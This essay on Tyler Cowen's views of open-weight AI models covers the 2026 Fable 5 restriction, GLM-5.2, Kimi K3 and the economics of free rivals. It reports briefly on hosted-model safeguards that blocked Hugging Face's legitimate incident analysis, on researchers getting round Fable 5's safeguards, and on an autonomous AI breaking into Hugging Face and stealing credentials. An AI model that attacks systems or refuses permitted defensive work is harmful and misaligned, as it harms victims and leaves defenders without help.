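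When he posted the excerpt, Cowen said that the recording was old and that he would now put some of the AI safety points differently, perhaps partly because he had changed his mind. He did not say which points.

Alexander, who worries more than Cowen does, still opposes fighting for a ban now. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and thinks the first small attack would panic the government into acting. Cowen made a similar prediction on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2024, saying that Washington would do little about AI until a headline-making incident and would then overreact. Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If the model that caused the panic had open weights, people would also already have copies of it by the time the government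 acted.

### Electricity companies and control of the world

By February 2026, several employees had resigned from AI companies over safety. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), Jon Finer asked Cowen which risks he took seriously. Cowen compared those employees to people quitting an electricity company in Edison's time because it had no plan to stop anyone from using electricity to kill. He called quitting for that reason "silly", since it would not have solved the problem. He thought society as a whole would have to rebuild itself around AI, as America had after its revolution, and he wasn't sure it would do this well.

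The comparison is fair in that no company can prevent every misuse of a general-purpose technology. But an electricity company keeps control of the supply and can disconnect a customer, which makes it more like the developer of a closed model. Electricity also became safer partly because governments imposed rules on wiring and appliances. And someone who misuses electricity can usually hurt only people nearby, whereas a pathogen can spread widely.

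Later in the conversation Jake Sullivan asked about the danger of losing control of AI, and Cowen answered that "humans have never controlled the world, for better or worse". He was talking about AI systems escaping human control, so it would be wrong to quote this as his view of criminals using them. Even as a general remark, it doesn't settle much about restriction, because governments can restrict who buys plutonium without controlling the world.

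### The order against Fable 5

Four months later the US government restricted a model on safety grounds, a step Cowen said crossed a new line. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Cowen, who advises Anthropic, warned in The Free Press that such a restriction "could cripple AI progress" and called the danger "debatable".

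Anthropic's tests support him on the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. So for that technique, the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

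The security expert Bruce Schneier said in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the order would not help, because the problem was the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of any comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls.

Fable 5 is a closed model, so any lesson for open weights is an inference, but the episode gives each side an argument. If older and cheaper models can do the same things, restricting a new one achieves little, whether it is open or closed. However, Anthropic's remedy depended on keeping the weights private. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic could apply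 the classifier to every user at once, whereas with an open model, the people Anthropic most needed to stop could leave it out.

Cowen expected open models to attract buyers because they have no kill switch, which matters to countries and companies that fear being cut off. They would accept a trade-off in quality, since open models are typically worse than the best American closed ones, as he noted in a passage that Cafe Hayek reprinted. The lack of a kill switch would also appeal to a ransomware gang.

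### GLM-5.2 on both sides of an attack

Days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios reports that two security firms found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, at roughly half the running cost. Hackers were soon discussing it on Russian-language forums. But Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale. Closed models of similar ability already existed, so the release mostly offered criminals privacy and a lower price. The marginal risk is real but apparently modest so far.

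The next month, GLM-5.2 helped the victim of an attack, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

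Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *When Guardrails Go Wrong* also uses the case to criticise overcautious safeguards, but accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Hugging Face's own report was more careful, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack but adding that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

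OpenAI's admission that its own model was responsible makes the incident more awkward for supporters of restriction, since a closed developer's model did the damage and an open one helped to clean it up. Still, this is a single case, and attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic already does for selected partners with Mythos 5. But that would not help a company that lacks access when an attack begins, and a company with access would still have to send its logs to an outsider.

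There is a good cybersecurity argument, then, for open models about as capable as GLM-5.2, but it is harder to make the same argument about biology. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, while developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer. Broad access to a model that helps people design pathogens could therefore give attackers a long head start.

### What Cowen has not answered

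Cowen has mostly replied to people who want to slow AI down in general. He does not appear to have answered the narrower argument that publishing a particular dangerous model is a mistake nobody can correct. Nor does he seem to have said how society should cope with unmonitored models that have lost their safeguards, or what a developer should do if tests showed that a model gave real help with a biological weapon. He brought up open models with Daron Acemoglu in July 2026 while discussing concentrated power. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, he expected the gains from AI to go to its users, as they had with electricity and antibiotics, whereas the misuse argument is about a small minority of those users.

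Cowen does share one premise of the case for restriction, that cheap destruction would be very dangerous. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said he was "greatly worried" about a world in which destroying a city with a nuclear weapon cost $50,000, and could easily imagine that world falling apart. He was thinking more of cheap energy than of AI, though he granted that AI could bring it sooner. He thought the danger would be very hard to control. He said the best strategy so far had been for relatively benevolent nations to become dominant, and he wanted the United States, Britain and some others to do so in AI.

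That is a reason to keep the best American weights in the United States. Weil made this argument a few months later, writing that it makes no sense to justify public spending on AI by the need to compete with China while also giving China some of the most powerful American models.

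## Do open models strengthen or weaken American AI?

Weil's complaint about giving American models to China is based on the idea that the two countries are in a race, and Cowen also thinks they are. In his March 2026 column in The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, he opposes having the government slow AI down because "our enemies won't". According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of the column, Cowen argued against nationalising AI development and against slowing it down, as Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to do with a moratorium on data centres. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and Cowen expected a government takeover to give competitors the lead.

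Cowen is more uneasy in the closing passage he posted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026). He wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and cited the Vietnam War as a reminder that America can do harm when nothing constrains it.

He did not mention open weights in that passage, and his argument could support either policy on them. If China will keep publishing good models whatever America does, then restrictions on American developers mostly hold back Americans. On the other hand, countries in an arms race don't usually publish their designs. Cowen addressed the question more specifically in July, in response to a Chinese model.

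### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came first in a popular ranking for web page design. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described it as "just about as good" as American models. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

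American officials had considered restrictions before. In 2025 the White House weighed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). On 20 July, Axios reported that K3 had revived the idea of a ban.

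On TBPN that day, Cowen said that any attempt to ban or sanction Chinese open models "is going to fail miserably", and pleaded with the administration to drop "this crusade". He asked how a ban would deal with multinationals, or with companies whose foreign affiliates used the models.

One of the hosts objected that K3 would be easier to ban than pirated music because, although anyone can copy the file, running it takes a rack of expensive servers. Cowen asked what the government would do once such models ran on people's own devices. That is a good answer for small models but not yet for K3, because its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far more than a phone can run. A ban on American cloud companies serving K3 would therefore have had some effect, though perhaps not a useful one. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, worries far more about open weights than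 Cowen does, but he still opposed a ban and thought hosting restrictions would send the business elsewhere.

Later that week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defended open-weight models but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and blacklisting "will be on the table" for such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, about one time in ten by one user's count, which is some evidence for the accusation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation explains part of K3's ability but not nearly all of it.

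The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Mowshowitz denies that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the proposal. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about a ban, but his statement covers only his own involvement.

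Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to the administration that smaller developers depended on Chinese models because they couldn't afford frontier ones. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that Suhail Doshi, who runs one such company, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of firms instantly. Willison (2026) noted that "almost every big name in AI" signed public letters supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but Dario Amodei wrote in a separate post that the company supported open models as long as they lacked dangerous capabilities. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to the developer's global revenue. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that K3 was evidence against such a rule, because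 China would keep releasing models while American companies waited for approval.

The administration backed off, at least for now, and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported that, by its explicit terms, the framework can't be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. Policy on Chinese models was still "far from resolved", and industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

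The government never imposed the ban, so Cowen's prediction that it would fail remains untested. His other claim, that many large American companies quietly use Chinese models, held up better. Those companies and the companies that sell to them were a major reason the administration retreated.

### "Words of wisdom"

That July, Cowen also published *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* on Marginal Revolution. Apart from Cowen's title, the post consists of passages from Ben Thompson's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. With that title, Cowen clearly endorses those passages, but not necessarily the rest of Thompson's article.

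Thompson explains China's openness with a business maxim, "commoditize your complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. China leads in robotics and many other kinds of manufacturing. If good AI models are nearly free, machines that need them become more attractive, and China sells more machines. Thompson points to a speech in which Xi called for openness as AI moves "from the digital world into the physical world". He adds that China also benefits if free models weaken the leading American labs.

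Some explanations are less strategic. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish weights partly because few people would pay for models that are behind. Export controls also leave them short of the chips they would need to serve customers themselves, which fits Moonshot's trouble with subscriptions. When Alibaba returned to open weights for its largest model that July, Thompson suspected the influence of Xi's speech, while Mowshowitz thought Alibaba's closed models hadn't been good enough to sell. If Thompson is right, China will probably keep giving models away even after it catches up. If Ball and Mowshowitz are right, Chinese companies may stop once they have models people will pay for.

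In the passages Cowen quoted, Thompson says the United States should loosen the limits on using Fable and Sol for cybersecurity, so that American defenders need not rely on a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did. He also says it should put American makers of open-weight models on an equal footing with Chinese ones. The American makers obey the closed labs' terms of service, which forbid distillation, while their Chinese competitors often don't. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Chinese models to get part of its training started. Thompson calls this "distilling the distillation", because the Chinese models had learned from American ones.

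Cowen made a similar point to TBPN, saying that American competitors should be able to proceed "on an even footing", but he didn't say what that would require. Thompson proposes a law protecting distillation to achieve this. Cowen left that proposal out of his excerpt, and Anthropic would presumably resist it.

The advice on cybersecurity is weaker than it looks. Thompson argues that models capable of serious attacks are already widely available, so restricting Fable mainly hurts defenders. But on 23 July British and American government testers reported that K3 performed significantly below other frontier models on cyber tasks. That supports his complaint that defenders have to use a worse model, but it also means the restrictions may still be denying attackers some capability.

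### How a free rival affects prices

The economic dispute is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are purely illustrative.

Suppose a closed lab does 100 million paid jobs a year, such as processing insurance claims. Each job costs the lab $4 to run and sells for $20, and the lab needs $1 billion a year to train its next model. Then someone releases an open model that is nearly as good. Cloud companies can run it for $6 a job, and competition among them brings the price down to $7. The lab can now charge at most $10 if customers think its model's better work is worth an extra $3, or $15 if they think it is worth an extra $8.

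| Situation | Price per job | Left after running costs | Left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open rival | $20 | $16 | $1.6 billion |
| Open rival, quality worth $3 more | $10 | $6 | $0.6 billion |
| Open rival, quality worth $8 more | $15 | $11 | $1.1 billion |

When the closed model is only slightly better, customers save $1 billion a year and the lab loses the same amount. Cloud companies also gain some business. The lab is then $400 million short of the cost of its next model and must borrow, find investors or sell more. It would need to sell about 167 million jobs at $10 each to cover the cost, which is possible because people buy more when the price halves.

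### Who pays for the next model?

After K3's launch, Ball argued in a post on X, which Mowshowitz reprints in full, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter companies from investing in more AI. He expected a world dominated by such models to end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. He recalled that when he worked in the White House, supporters of open models had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

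Ball's employer sells closed models, which is a reason to treat his argument with caution, but he did not call for a ban and he stands by his 2024 writing in favour of open source. His lobbying story is only an anecdote, though it illustrates the problem he describes. The people who wanted free models had not found a private buyer for them.

Thompson replies that a free model still costs money to run. For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. But K3 reportedly uses many more tokens to reach an answer, which can cancel out the saving. On one set of word puzzles, it cost more to run than Fable. Thompson thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest running costs for work of a given quality, because they reach each level of ability months before others and spend that time making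 it cheaper. In a market where everyone charges the same price, the supplier with the lowest costs keeps the most profit.

He also expects sales to grow much faster than the cost of training, which would let closed labs prosper at lower prices. Ball's argument depends on this forecast being wrong. For now, prices are high because a chip shortage keeps the labs from supplying as much frontier AI as customers want. The labs will lose some of their profit margin when the shortage ends, with or without Chinese competition.

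Ball's claim about investment may also be too broad. Somebody has to buy chips to run open models, and Coogan says in *The AI Cold War* that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought K3 would increase chip demand. So total spending on data centres could rise even as the reward for training the best model falls.

Nvidia and its allies argued that open models also speed up innovation. Nvidia sells chips to both sides, so it would benefit from that policy in any case. Mowshowitz accepts that published models help other developers catch up and build new things. But he thinks that if all frontier models had to be open, developers would gain less from being first, and that this would probably outweigh those benefits. He also doubts that large companies would fund free frontier models the way Google funds Android, because the models cost so much.

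Cowen argues that open models and closed American ones are "complements". On TBPN he said that people fear losing access to American models, which he called "partly our fault", and that they are more willing to commit to American systems when an open model is available as a fallback. For instance, a foreign insurer that remembers the Fable order might still build on Fable if it could switch to K3 in an emergency. In the example above, the open rival would still lower the lab's price but would also bring it more customers.

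The mechanism is plausible, but Cowen gave no evidence of how large its effect is, and there is evidence of the opposite effect. Companies were already moving from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Some customers can use an open model as a backup to an American one, while others can use it as a replacement. Cowen's claim holds only if American companies gain more revenue from the availability of backups than they lose to replacements and lower prices.

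### How far behind are open models?

Estimates from July 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months, partly because they measure different things:

- Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3–5 months, from a debated 6–9.
- Mowshowitz, going by benchmarks and users' reports, put it at four months or more, and most likely six.
- A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also put K3 six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, though ahead of Google and Meta.
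- Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills before K3 appeared and found a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 a year earlier.
- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight months for the quality of K3's initial training, before the later stages where distillation helps most.

Shorter estimates of the gap tend to come from standard tests, which may overstate K3's ability. Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and several users found K3 weaker on difficult work than its scores suggested. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models at 90 percent of the capabilities of American ones, but customers may pay most for the remaining 10 percent. The gap also grows each day that Chinese labs release nothing and shrinks when they release a new model.

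Ball's argument depends heavily on how many months pass before the open rival arrives. Suppose the lab in the example has six months, and customers then value the lab's better quality at $3 a job. The lab earns $800 million in the first half of the year and $300 million in the second, enough to pay for its next model. With three months, it earns $850 million over the year, which is not enough. Ball's argument therefore holds only if the gap is short or training is very expensive. Cowen and Thompson's argument holds only if open models are close enough to serve as a real alternative, but far enough behind that people still pay for American models.

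People who want to delay dangerous releases need a longer gap between closed and open models. When open models were at least six months behind, a developer had good reason to restrict a new model for two months while defenders fixed their software, according to mtslive's *Moonshot's Red Queen*. If an open equivalent arrives almost at once, the delay protects very little. K3's poor results on cyber tasks suggest that there was still time for such delays in July 2026, but Mowshowitz expected an open model to match Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for hacking, by the end of the year.
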